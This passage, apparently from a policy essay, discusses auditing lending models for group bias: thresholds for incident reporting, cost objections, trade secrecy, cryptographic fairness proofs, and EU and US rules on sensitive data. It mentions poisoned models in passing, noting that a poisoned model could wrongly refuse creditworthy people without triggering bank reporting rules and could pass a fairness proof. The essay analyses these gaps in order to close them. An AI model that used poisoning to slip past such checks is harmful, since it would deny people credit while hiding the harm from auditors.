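A full audit after every update would be excessive. A lender could instead run an automatic comparison after each update and call in an outside auditor if a group's results changed sharply. Repeated tests produce more false alarms, as do tests of many groups, so the comparison could use stricter thresholds.

Incident reporting could also cover harm to groups. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, and providers will generally have 15 days to report one. US banks must tell their supervisors within 36 hours about computer incidents that seriously disrupt their business. A poisoned model that refused a few hundred creditworthy people wouldn't disrupt the bank's business, so the bank probably wouldn't have to report it. A reporting threshold based on the change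 in one group's error rate would catch such cases.

### Cost, secrecy and sensitive data

The most common objection is cost. According to the Omnibus, missing standards and late preparations by national authorities made the AI Act's burden heavier than expected. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Omnibus fixed little, because it delayed excessive demands on high-risk systems but left them in place. MedTech Europe's complaint about parallel rules also has some merit, because a manufacturer that reports the same test to two authorities in two formats spends money without making patients safer.

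These arguments support simplifying the procedures more than dropping the tests. Sampling 30 logged decisions, or checking 20 of a district's recorded defaults, costs little. Having experts confirm labels or training a large model repeatedly costs much more, and a small lender may be unable to afford either. Regulators could scale the requirements to the number of people a model affects and put the main burden on suppliers that sell one model to many customers.

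A legal requirement achieves little if nobody enforces it. When Lucas Wright and colleagues looked for the audits that New York's hiring law requires employers to publish, they found them for only 18 of 391 employers. The law applies only to tools that play a large part in a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether their tools do, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking it.

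Companies also object that an audit would expose trade secrets. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a related conflict in February 2025, after a woman was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that a company can't refuse to explain a decision simply by citing secrecy. The company must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. An auditor could similarly inspect a model on the company's own computers, under a confidentiality agreement, and publish only the results.

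Cryptography may reduce the conflict further. In 2023 Ali Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues described a way to prove that a decision tree was trained with a fairness constraint without revealing the tree or its data. The proof doesn't show that the data were true, so a model trained with the constraint on poisoned records would pass the check.

Privacy is a harder objection, because testing for racial bias requires knowing people's race. For most loans other than mortgages, US Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask applicants their race, except to test their own compliance. Lenders that never ask have to infer race from names and addresses, which can hide most of a real gap between racial groups.

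EU data protection law normally restricts the use of data on ethnicity or health, though not on age or sex. The European Parliament and Council relaxed this restriction in the Omnibus through a new Article 4a, which lets providers and users of AI systems process the restricted data to detect and correct bias, if no other data would do and they follow strict safeguards. Article 4a therefore permits a lender that buys its model from a supplier to test for bias, but does not require it to.

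Two of those safeguards could hinder an audit. The company may not send the data to other parties or give them access, which seems to rule out using an independent auditor to examine the data. It must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. An investigator who later suspected an attack might be unable to repeat the original comparison or check whether someone had altered the group field.

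Michael Veale and Reuben Binns suggested in 2017 that a trusted third party could hold sensitive data for fairness tests, so that the company never sees them. If the company had collected the data under Article 4a, that article's ban on sharing would be an obstacle, but people could consent to give the information directly to the third party. Those who consent may differ from those who don't, so the auditor would still have to check whether the model treats the two groups alike.
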